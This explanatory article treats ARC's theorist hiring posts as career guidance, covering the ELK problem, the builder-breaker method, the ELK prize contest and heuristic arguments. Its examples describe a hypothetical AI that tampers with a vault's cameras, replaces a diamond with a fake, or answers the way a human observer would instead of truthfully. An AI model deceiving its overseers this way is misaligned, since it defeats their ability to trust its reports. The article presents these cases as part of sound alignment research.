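# The Alignment Research Center's hiring posts for theorists as career guidance

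## ARC and its first call for researchers, December 2021 to early 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It published calls for researchers in December 2021 and June 2023. Both were short job advertisements, but ARC used them to describe the backgrounds and work habits that suit its research, and people considering the field have read them as career advice.

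Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, uses the word "alignment" more narrowly than many people do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant might buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine learning system (one that engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand), and "what the operator wants" is even harder to define.

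Much alignment research is experimental. A team trains a model, looks for bad behaviour, changes the training and looks again. Theorists study training methods that nobody has yet run, and try to work out through argument, mathematics and algorithm design whether they would produce an honest system. When a reader asked how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) differed from other groups, it replied that it could nearly always rule out an algorithm without an experiment, so its researchers worked almost entirely with pen and paper. In *My research methodology* (2021), when he was about to recruit theorists, Christiano expected applied work to dwarf theory in the end, even if theorists found a really good algorithm. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that there would be no big theoretical insight and that only empirical work would matter.

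Christiano had done both kinds of work himself. Filan (2021), introducing him in an interview that December, says he did a doctorate in learning theory (the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data), then alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. He left in January 2021. *Alignment Research Center*, Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates his announcement of ARC to 27 April. A few days later, in a public question-and-answer session (*AMA*, 2021), Christiano explained that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He hoped to hire about two researchers that year, probably people who wanted to do his kind of theory. If things went well, he imagined the staff doubling every year or two. ARC planned to find algorithms that AI companies could adopt straight away and that would leave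 them better placed for harder alignment problems later.

ARC judges a method by a worst-case standard. The method must work however far developers scale AI up and however a model works inside, so one plausible failure is enough to reject it. Even an unlikely failure counts as plausible to Christiano if the story of how it happens doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. The method must also be competitive, so it cannot make the resulting AI much weaker or more expensive.

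One reason to hold a method to that standard comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry that a method which works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. It is also often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its home page that the approach may miss methods that exploit some structure real models happen to have. The standard may also be impossible to meet. Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looked as if it met it.

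In 2021 ARC was applying this standard to the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it internally believes, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, yet the AI must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. If people could ask the AI whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could avoid those sequences.

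Christiano and colleagues also state the problem more exactly. Given a model trained in the ordinary way for some task, a solution to ELK supplies a modified model that can also answer questions, together with a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the original and do the original task about as well. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The difficulty is that they have no formal definition of "knows". They rely instead on clear cases, where the model understands the question and gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, while also predicting the consequences of the truth. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that its researchers could describe such a failure for every training strategy they had thought of.

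### What ARC asked for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released the ELK report and its first hiring post on the same day, 14 December 2021. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the ELK report, ARC told readers who were excited by the research that it was hiring. It also invited questions, however basic, because it wanted people to understand the work well enough to start doing it themselves. In the hiring post, *ARC is hiring!*, Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu referred applicants to the report as probably the best introduction to the work. They were ARC's only research staff and wanted to hire one or two more people in early 2022, who would help define the research as well as carry it out.

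Christiano and Xu wanted people to apply "most of all" if they felt excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. A counterexample is a specific, describable case in which a proposed method gives the wrong result. Suppose the vault's builders train the AI only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. The AI might instead learn to give whatever answer a person watching the footage would give. It would then be right on every training question and wrong whenever the footage was misleading. Christiano and Xu were looking for people who would read this and immediately want to repair the method, or to find a counterexample to the repair. This tests interest more than credentials, and a reader can try it in an afternoon or two.

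They then named four signs that someone might be an especially good fit: being creative and generative; having experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalizing concepts; having a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science; and having thought a lot about alignment. They gave a reason only for the broad knowledge, so readers have to infer the other reasons from the work itself.

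Christiano and Xu used "creative and generative" to describe, for instance, someone who already had some ideas for ELK, "even if they don't work". The worst-case standard probably explains this. If a single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, nearly every proposal fails, and a researcher who produces careful ideas slowly will soon have nothing to work on. An applicant with several failed ideas had at least shown that they could keep going. ARC also believed that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies.

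Experience with algorithms is clearly relevant, since a proposal for ELK is a training algorithm. The relevance of proofs is less obvious, because the ELK report argues mostly in prose and diagrams. But the report compares its looseness to that of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that it could be made formal if necessary. People who have proved theorems have practice telling that kind of looseness from the kind that hides a mistake. Experience formalizing concepts is useful because ELK depends on a notion of knowledge that nobody has managed to define. All of this is inference, though Christiano had said something close to it in the spring, when he advised newcomers to have "beaten your head against a few problems" and then made them work.

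Christiano and Xu explained that they wanted broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science because ARC often drew its test cases and counterexamples from these fields. In the main test case in the ELK report, the AI and the human each understand the world through a Bayes net, a network that assigns probabilities to the values of variables and uses arrows to show which variables depend on which. The AI's network might record what is at every point in space, while the human's has an entry for where the diamond is. A simple rule translates one into the other in that example, but there may be no such rule in other cases, and much of the report concerns what happens without one. ARC also considered an AI that reasons by deduction from premises that a neural network generates. Knowing many such models gives a researcher more ways to look for cases where a proposal fails.

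It mattered to ARC that an applicant had thought a lot about alignment, "especially in the limit of very powerful AI systems", most likely because the failures that worried ARC involve an AI that understands things its overseers do not. The models of 2021 were too weak to show many of these failures, so experience with them would not bring such failures to mind. There was also so little relevant public work that Christiano had told newcomers in the spring they might as well read basically all of it and then form their own views on the core questions.

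That spring advice overlaps heavily with the four signs, but Christiano was then advising junior alignment researchers in general, and he put a reasonably deep understanding of machine learning at the top of his list, along with being able to implement its algorithms and run experiments. He thought his own three to six months of learning the subject had been useful, and would probably recommend the same to others. None of this is in the hiring post, probably because Christiano and Xu were filling a pen-and-paper job and had no need to ask for it. A reader who treats the four signs as preparation for alignment research as a whole would therefore skip the machine learning that Christiano had put first.

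Despite the omission, ARC's work focused on machine learning, though it did not depend entirely on future AI being built that way. A reader of the forum post asked whether the work assumed that future AI would be based on machine learning rather than older rule-based methods or something more exotic. Christiano answered that transformative AI based on machine learning was plausible and accounted for a significant part of the total risk. He thought ARC's work was reasonably likely to be useful in other cases too, because the same basic difficulties would probably arise in different forms. He also found it useful to think concretely about something that already exists.

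Another reader asked how ARC compared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older group that also works on alignment theory. ARC replied that it faced many of the same issues but that its style was "algorithm-first" where MIRI's was "understanding-first". It added that most MIRI researchers probably thought ARC's goal was out of reach without some philosophical breakthrough, while ARC itself was perhaps 50-50 on that question. An applicant drawn mainly to the philosophy of agency and values would have found less of it at ARC. The ELK report lists the incoherence of human values and the theory of rational decision among the topics it deliberately sets aside.

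### Applying

ARC did not require a research background. Christiano and Xu were open to anyone excited about working on alignment, including people who had never done research or had done it in another field. The four signs suggested that someone would be an especially good fit, but applicants did not need all of them. Christiano and Xu told readers to "err on the side of sending in an application", explaining that hiring would be a priority and that they did not mind reading a lot of applications. This shows that applications were welcome and that there was little downside to applying, but not how likely an applicant was to get one of the one or two places.

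The advertisement's LessWrong text also appears on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, as the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring*. The version on the center's own website, *ARC is hiring!*, has the same test and four signs but different practical details.

| | LessWrong and Alignment Forum | ARC's own site |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Researchers | Full-time researchers and interns |
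| First stage | A series of interviews of one to two hours | A remote interview of two hours |
| Second stage | A paid day-long work sample | A day onsite |
| Pay | $150,000–400,000, depending on experience | The same range per year; $15,000 a month for interns |
| Later note | Round over, applications still open on a rolling basis | Round over |

The version on ARC's site is probably the later one, since ARC added internships only in January 2022. Both versions say that ARC preferred a longer trial where possible, though it accepted that this was not practical for everyone. ARC also wanted people who could work from Berkeley, but would discuss remote arrangements for great candidates. The full day of work fits the rest of the post, because an employer that does not select on degrees or publications has to see people do the job or something close to it.

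ARC posted its internship call on 3 January 2022, the day it had planned to start reading applications. It offered internships of one to three months, particularly for summer 2022, to undergraduates, graduate students and anyone considering a career change. The pay was equivalent to $180,000 a year, within the range for full-time staff. ARC reused the test and the four signs from the December post, so it was looking for the same things in interns as in permanent staff. It now urged people to apply even if they were unsure they would fit. It later closed the internship applications as well.

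ARC also encouraged people to try the work without applying for anything, by offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 in a contest for ELK proposals. It recommended the problem as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". *ELK first round contest winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. By June 2023, when ARC published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, its permanent theory team consisted of Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton.

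## How ARC's researchers worked in 2022 and what that demanded of them

In its first hiring post, ARC asked applicants, above all, whether proposing algorithms and counterexamples excited them. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues describe this work as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method for training an honest AI, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where that method fails. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his research as basically alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails.

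The builder starts a round by proposing a training strategy. The breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the AI and the people training it each understand the world. The builder then explains what an honest AI would do in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest AI that the same training might produce instead. The builder can still argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, for instance by asking for more and more detail until the scenario contradicts itself. If that works, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

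Christiano and colleagues play several rounds in the ELK report. Their first strategy, training only on easy questions, may produce a "human simulator", an AI that answers as a person watching the footage would. The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then tell the AI what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. An AI that copied the observer would now get training questions wrong. The breaker responds with an AI that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. It would pass the training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

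Christiano treats a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", but the breaker can still be proven wrong. In *My research methodology*, he considers a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. He imagines it failing because the AI simulates the world atom by atom and never represents anything people care about. This story turns out to be impossible, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But he can still imagine the method failing if the AI's model is only somewhat lower-level, or more alien, than a human's, so he goes back to improving or replacing the method.

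The game can end well in two ways. The builder may find a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every known strategy and makes the researchers doubt that ELK is possible. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or would at least understand clearly what makes it difficult.

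### Xu's four modes

Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) tries to explain how anyone thinks of an algorithm, which none of the above does. It came largely out of conversations with Christiano, and Xu presents it as one way of doing one kind of research. In his view, the theorist aims for an intuition about the problem so precise and consistent that writing down the rules behind it produces the algorithm. He divides the work into four modes.

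In the first, the researcher decides what should happen in real cases by working through many of them by hand. For ELK this meant asking what an honest answer would look like if the AI modelled the world as a low-level physics simulation, or as logical sentences with rules for deducing more of them. ARC had what Xu calls a small breakthrough when it worked out an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The researchers then had at least one case where they knew extremely precisely what they wanted. Xu thinks it is fine to stay unsure about most other cases.

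At this point a researcher can try a few "potshots", algorithms aimed directly at the real problem. The problem might turn out to be easy, and if it isn't, the failures show where the difficulty lies. Xu counts most of the proposals in the ELK report as potshots. ARC had thought there was a real chance that one of them would work, but none did.

In the second mode, the researcher carries their judgments over to cases simple enough to work out completely on paper, because real cases are so complicated that it is hard to tell what an algorithm would do in them. Xu recommends specifying every detail of the simple case, if possible as a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and then checking that one's judgments are consistent. For example, "a AND b" is logically the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", so a researcher who wants different answers for the two has made a mistake.

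In the third mode, researchers state a general algorithm that gives the right result in the simple cases without treating any of them specially. Xu suggests that they ask how they knew the right answer in a given case, and whether a very similar case would have the same answer. In trying to state the algorithm, they often discover that they were using different rules in different cases without noticing. They may also find that all their examples share a property that the algorithm depends on and that other cases lack.

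The fourth mode is finding a case where the algorithm does something unwanted. Xu considers this much easier than the rest if the earlier work was precise. Suppose someone wants a method that sorts a list of n items in fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons. For the four-item list 4, 2, 1, 3, the limit is 16 comparisons, so a single run may rule out a method. If the requirement were only "fast enough", there would be nothing definite to check. When the algorithm does fail, the researcher asks whether it would also fail in a similar real case, and returns to an earlier mode with a better idea of what is needed.

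In practice the modes overlap. Xu commonly spends a day or two mainly in one of them, but would start to worry after more than about three days in one alone. Researchers use each mode to correct their work in the others. Someone who stays in one for too long loses that feedback, and could easily spend a week refining an algorithm for simple cases that have nothing to do with the real problem.

### The two cameras

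Xu gives a small version of the vault as an example of the second mode. There are two cameras, x and y. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. With d for "the diamond is there", and hx and hy for "someone has hacked camera x" and "someone has hacked camera y", the rules are:

x = d OR hx

y = d OR hy

The AI tracks d, hx and hy, and people ask it whether the diamond is there. Answering with d would clearly be right. Xu compares this with two other rules, "x AND y" and "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy". The table covers all eight possible situations, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

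| d | hx | hy | x | y | x AND y | d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The rule "x AND y" is a simple version of the human simulator. It reports a diamond whenever both cameras show one, much as a person watching the footage would. It agrees with d in seven rows and fails in the fourth, where the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. The training data would distinguish this rule from the honest one only if it included that situation with the correct label, but people watching the cameras would label it wrong.

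"d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" never gives "yes" when the diamond is missing. But it gives "no" in the last three rows, where the diamond is there and someone has hacked at least one camera. Xu asks whether this rule would also be acceptable and leaves the question open. It might be good enough for choosing plans, since the only good outcomes it rejects involve tampering, but in those three rows "no" is a false answer to the question people asked. A researcher with only a vague idea of "honesty" might never have noticed that there was a choice to make.

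The example can also illustrate the other two modes. One natural algorithm (Xu doesn't propose it) looks for the variable that affects both cameras, which is d, since each hack affects only one. The algorithm fails if a single hack takes over both cameras, so that hx = hy = h. Both rules then become "d OR h". Swapping d and h leaves them unchanged, so no algorithm that uses only the formulas can tell a diamond from a hack.

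Xu asks what structure the simplified model is missing, rather than taking this as proof that ELK is hopeless. When a simple case looks impossible, he generally checks whether the real case still seems solvable and, if it does, tries to work out what the simple version left out. He also suggests complicating the example, perhaps with something that can block a camera's view, or with a complicated circuit that produces d, hx and hy together so they are no longer independent.

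### The temperament it takes

Xu considers being specific the most important habit in research, especially in theory, where good feedback from experiments is scarce. An example can be specific without being realistic. He thinks "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" is a worse example than strings of 1,000 bits drawn from a stated probability distribution, where a string counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. The pictures contain a lot of structure that nobody has described, and an argument can depend on it without anyone noticing.

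The work also requires people to give up their own ideas, sometimes after years. Until mid-2017 Christiano thought that something like iterated amplification, his proposal for using AI assistants to help people evaluate an AI's behaviour, might work without too many big changes. *My research methodology* describes how he later looked for and found a story in which that whole family of methods would fail. He then did the same to a proposed replacement. When he cannot break a broad idea, he fills in the details, because a more concrete algorithm is easier to attack. This work would suit someone who enjoys finding out exactly why an idea is wrong, even when it is their own. Someone who gets attached to their proposals, or is satisfied with a vague feeling that something won't work, would probably find it much harder.

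Some of the work is tedious. Under the heading "Have courage", Xu quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos on John von Neumann. Faced with an ugly infinite series, many mathematicians would look for a different counterexample, but von Neumann recognised the series and carried on with an enormous calculation. The camera table has only eight rows, but each extra variable doubles that number, so adding just a few can mean a lot of checking.

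But Xu also advises asking "what do I hope to learn?" before any calculation. He thinks that exploring without a purpose is seldom useful, and that some lines of research are fun to think about but lead nowhere. He prefers to try several next steps before going far with any one. Over days and weeks, he wants concrete examples or algorithms that show progress, not just a feeling of understanding more, so an algorithm rejected because of a clear counterexample would count as a good week's work.

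### Feedback without experiments

A sceptic could reply that all this discipline still happens on paper. Without experiments, in which a model's unexpected behaviour can show researchers that they are wrong, theorists could keep believing their mistakes indefinitely. Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) raises this worry about alignment theory in general, even though Karnofsky sat on ARC's board and admired its work. He writes that in such a new field it would be very easy to spend years making "fake progress".

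Xu accepts that the shortage of high-quality real-world feedback makes theory harder than experimental work, but he thinks theorists can get enough feedback to make steady progress. Like experimentalists, they explore data, form hypotheses and try to disprove them, using thought experiments, toy examples and calculations as their data. As evidence he quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes how people solve major problems by trying a method on a simple case, discovering what the method depends on, finding counterexamples and starting again, often over years or decades. Karnofsky thinks the worst-case standard also helps because it lets researchers get through many ideas quickly and expect some concrete progress every day.

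This answers part of the objection. Anyone can check the fourth row of the camera table and see that "x AND y" is wrong, and no experiment would make that clearer. But the table cannot show whether a real AI keeps anything like a variable d, and critics of the method have said that neural networks do not learn such tidy things. Christiano agrees, but argues in *My research methodology* that powerful models will probably still take some steps that resemble logical deduction or simulating physics, and that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail in toy cases, but a much weaker reason to trust methods that pass. Christiano recognised this, since he expected experiments to turn up failures that nobody had foreseen on paper.

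Christiano also concedes that a traditional theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded than his own. A computer scientist who imagines a network on which an algorithm runs slowly can list every point and connection in it, but nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree, and points to early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions. Even so, ARC's researchers had to judge which stories to take seriously, and a newcomer could learn to do that only through practice.

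### The prize contest as a public trial

In January and February 2022 ARC ran a contest for ELK proposals that was open to anyone. To win at least $5,000, an entrant had to suggest a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. The strategy only had to force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample, even if it didn't solve ELK. For the top prize of $50,000, the idea also had to be one that ARC had not considered, and either look promising enough or need a new idea to break it. ARC warned entrants that the breaker would often imagine a model that does exactly what its training rewards, however perverse the result. It also suspected that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to depend on what happens inside the model.

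Karnofsky said the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC. He encouraged people to enter but expected most of them to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He thought a general technical background was probably very important for doing well enough to be hired, but a background in alignment was not. He thought much of what ARC needed was the ability to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

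ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000.

Outsiders played the builder in one family of proposals, which required an AI's answers to change smoothly. The results list Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, for this idea. In one example, a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting a fake picture in front of the camera twice as fast as before. By the tenth robbery, the picture goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it being put there. An honest AI would describe the ninth and tenth robberies in almost the same way, but a human simulator would suddenly switch to reporting that the diamond was safe. Penalising sudden changes might therefore favour honesty. The Alignment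 Research Center countered with an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so even this AI's honest answers would jump after a tiny internal change.

The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. Most, however, explored approaches that its researchers had already considered. This suggests that outsiders could learn within weeks to come up with the same kinds of ideas as ARC's own staff, although the report they all started from would also have pushed them in similar directions.

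Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC's theory team, had also won $10,000 in the contest for one proposal and another $5,000 for one written with Holly Mandel. That fits the contest's purpose of finding researchers, though it doesn't show that the prizes led to the job. The contest was a rough test of ability. ARC admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and using slightly different standards in the contest's two halves, and it told entrants that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

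## The 2023 post and its turn to mathematics

In June 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put more weight than in its first hiring round on a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. It explained that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Applicants no longer needed to have thought a lot about alignment, though ARC had listed this as one of four signs of good fit in 2021. As before, ARC did not require a research record.

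ARC was still trying to solve ELK, now by working out why a model gives a particular answer. The reasons matter because an honest AI and a human simulator can give the same answer for different reasons. For about a year, ARC had been looking for a way to state such reasons precisely enough for a computer to work with them, using what it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate without proof, and new considerations can change the estimate.

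### Estimates that new arguments can change

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common habit in mathematics and physics. People who know the probabilities of two events, but nothing about how the events are related, multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen. If they later notice a connection, they revise the estimate.

Suppose that a is true half the time and b is true a quarter of the time. The first estimate for both being true is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Then someone points out that b implies a. This means both are true exactly when b is true, so the estimate rises to 1/4. The first estimate was wrong, but it was sensible for someone who did not yet know that b implies a.

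Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying N by this probability twice, once for each number in the pair, gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for other divisors raises the estimate by about 30%. The same method fails completely for pairs that differ by one, because one of the two numbers is always even.

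Some connections are much harder to notice. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but the simple argument implies that one almost certainly exists. Correcting the argument depends on noticing an intricate identity that turns any solution into further ones.

Mathematicians have exact rules for checking proofs but not for checking arguments like these. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator always gives an answer, even before it has received any arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and repeating an argument should not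 change the estimate. If the arguments include a proof that the quantity cannot be negative, the estimate should not be negative. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

They do not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a correct argument can make it worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, so that the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually do so.

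Eric Neyman writes in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that heuristic arguments are common in number theory, theoretical computer science and discrete mathematics, but that little earlier work tries to formalize the rules behind them. This may be another reason ARC did not ask for experience in alignment, since a mathematician new to the field had little specialist literature to catch up on.

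The June 2023 post compares heuristic arguments with two more familiar ways of establishing how a system behaves:

| | Human understandable | Machine verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident and final** | | Formal proof |
| **Uncertain and open to revision** | Mechanistic interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Its explanations are for people to read, and new evidence can overturn them. A computer can check a formal proof, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that researchers should expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. ARC wanted explanations that a computer could check, even if that meant giving up certainty, and it left the remaining cell of the table empty.

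The Alignment Research Center saw two uses for such explanations. One was to make interpretability more exact, since researchers define some of its central concepts, such as a "feature" of a network, only informally. The other was to detect unusual behaviour. In the vault example, the AI predicts footage of a diamond during training, usually because the diamond is there, and researchers would look for an argument that explains these predictions. If the AI predicted the same footage for a new plan but the argument no longer explained the prediction, they would treat the plan as suspect. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

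### The sample problems as a self-test

ARC told readers that the best way to find out whether they could contribute was to look at its recent problems. It gave three examples: repairing a method called cumulant propagation, completing matrices, and finding gliders in the Game of Life.

Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator called cumulant propagation in an appendix and consider it inadequate. It estimates the average result of a long calculation with random inputs by tracking, step by step, averages, covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and similar measures for larger groups of quantities. To save time, it can track only some of these and treat the rest as zero, but then it sometimes estimates that the average of a square is negative, which is impossible.

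They give an example with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we call it c, then:

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2c = −1.2 + 2c

Cumulant propagation sets c to zero, which gives an average of −1.2. This is a mistake because X and Z both follow Y closely, so they can't be unrelated. Algebra shows that c must lie between 0.62 and 1. Christiano and colleagues think the best guess is probably 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42.

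They rejected the obvious repair, replacing every negative estimate with zero, because it throws away all the information that went into the estimate and because a simple version would break the rule about sums. For covariances, tracking every pair of quantities avoids the problem but makes the calculation moderately slower. For larger groups, they knew of no solution that didn't make the calculation exponentially slower.

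The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two purely mathematical questions related to this problem. The first is whether the missing entries in a large square table of numbers can be filled in so that it could be a table of covariances, with no combination of the quantities having a negative variance. For the table of X, Y and Z the answer is yes, since 0.81 works. The difficulty is speed, because the method has to run in time roughly proportional to the number of rows times the number of known entries. In the second question, a valid way to fill the gaps is known to exist, and the task is to find one just as quickly. ARC would also have paid for good evidence that no method could be fast enough.

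The glider problem is less formal, and it poses the vault problem in a world with much simpler laws, the Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Scientists cannot see the grid and have only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires in 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire 100 steps after the first in only 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists see this in 0.01%, a hundred times as often, because a glider takes 100 steps to travel from one sensor to the other. The scientists have trained a model that reproduces the readings. They want to use an argument about the inside of that model to tell whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, rather than coincidence or something tampering with the sensors.

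ARC did not explain how readers should judge their own attempts. A reader could reasonably start by working out the limits on c without help, proposing a general rule for filling in missing covariances, and looking for a table where the rule gives an impossible result. For the gliders, a reader could write a rule for "caused by a glider" and try to design a machine for which it gives the wrong answer. Someone who enjoys this, and can say exactly why their first rule failed, has good reason to apply. These exercises test mathematical skill more directly than the 2021 post did, but still involve the same cycle of proposals and counterexamples.

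Solving the matrix problems would be far too high a bar. ARC warned in the hiring post that they were unusually difficult, and its *Matrix completion prize results*, published later in 2023, lists three $500 awards for useful partial work and no complete solution. In a later note on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, Christiano wrote that he strongly suspected the first problem had no solution at the precision ARC wanted, and he advised people not to start on it. A reader who spent a month on that problem and made no progress would have learned very little about their own ability.

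ARC's next steps also give some idea of the work. Its researchers had wanted an estimator that would never give a negative variance for any combination of quantities. Neyman then proved a related result: no fast estimator can turn every general proof that a quantity is never negative into non-negative estimates while keeping the other properties ARC wanted, unless two classes of problem that complexity theorists believe to be different are the same. After this and the contest, ARC planned to settle for a weaker guarantee, covering only the combinations for which someone had supplied a proof. In January 2024, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) solved a weaker version of the matrix problems, in which the running time may grow much faster as the required precision increases. ARC had expected even this version to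 be challenging.

### The job and the selection process

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared the daily work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The team broke problems into smaller ones, which researchers mostly worked on independently, checking in with a research adviser about twice a week. Researchers also spent a significant part of their time deciding what the team should work on, often at a weekly group meeting, and ARC wanted new staff to help with this. The team was small, with zero to three temporary members at a time alongside the permanent staff, but it shared an office with other alignment groups, such as Redwood Research.

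Applicants first took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, then had a 30-minute non-technical phone call and spent a day onsite. The first hiring round had begun with interviews rather than a test. ARC aimed to give a final decision within six weeks of an application, and the salary range had not changed.

ARC expected most people to start as visiting researchers for one to three months, so that it could judge whether a permanent job would suit them. It expected to invite about half of them to stay. It would also hire people directly into permanent positions, but probably only if they had a "legible research track-record", one that an outsider could readily assess. People without a research record could therefore join mainly as visitors, and visitors had to be able to take a job that might well end after three months. The forecast of one half covered only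 people who had already passed the selection process, so it can't be used to estimate an ordinary applicant's chances.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, a reader asked whether ARC was looking for people at the level of the mathematical olympiads. Jacob Hilton replied that the test questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible. He said ARC cared more about research ability than about solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also looked at other evidence, such as past research. He admitted that research ability is very hard to assess.

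Another reader wondered why the post mentioned physics. Hilton thought that theoretical physicists did similar mathematical problem solving, though he noted that he was not a physicist. A few topics in ARC's work also appear in quantum field theory, but he did not consider that a strong reason to prefer physicists. The areas that came up often were probability theory, computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory problems require) and discrete mathematics. Applicants did not need much experience in these areas, but they had to be able to learn what the work required. Someone deciding what to study could reasonably treat them as a reading list rather than as courses to finish before applying.

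A third reader planned to spend a few months on independent interpretability research and asked whether it was better to apply early. Hilton saw a small advantage in applying early, because ARC could grow only at a limited rate. But ARC had no fixed number of places, and if it ran out of capacity, it would very likely still want to hire a strong candidate later. He suggested applying whenever the reader felt comfortable.

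### Whether the problems were worth solving

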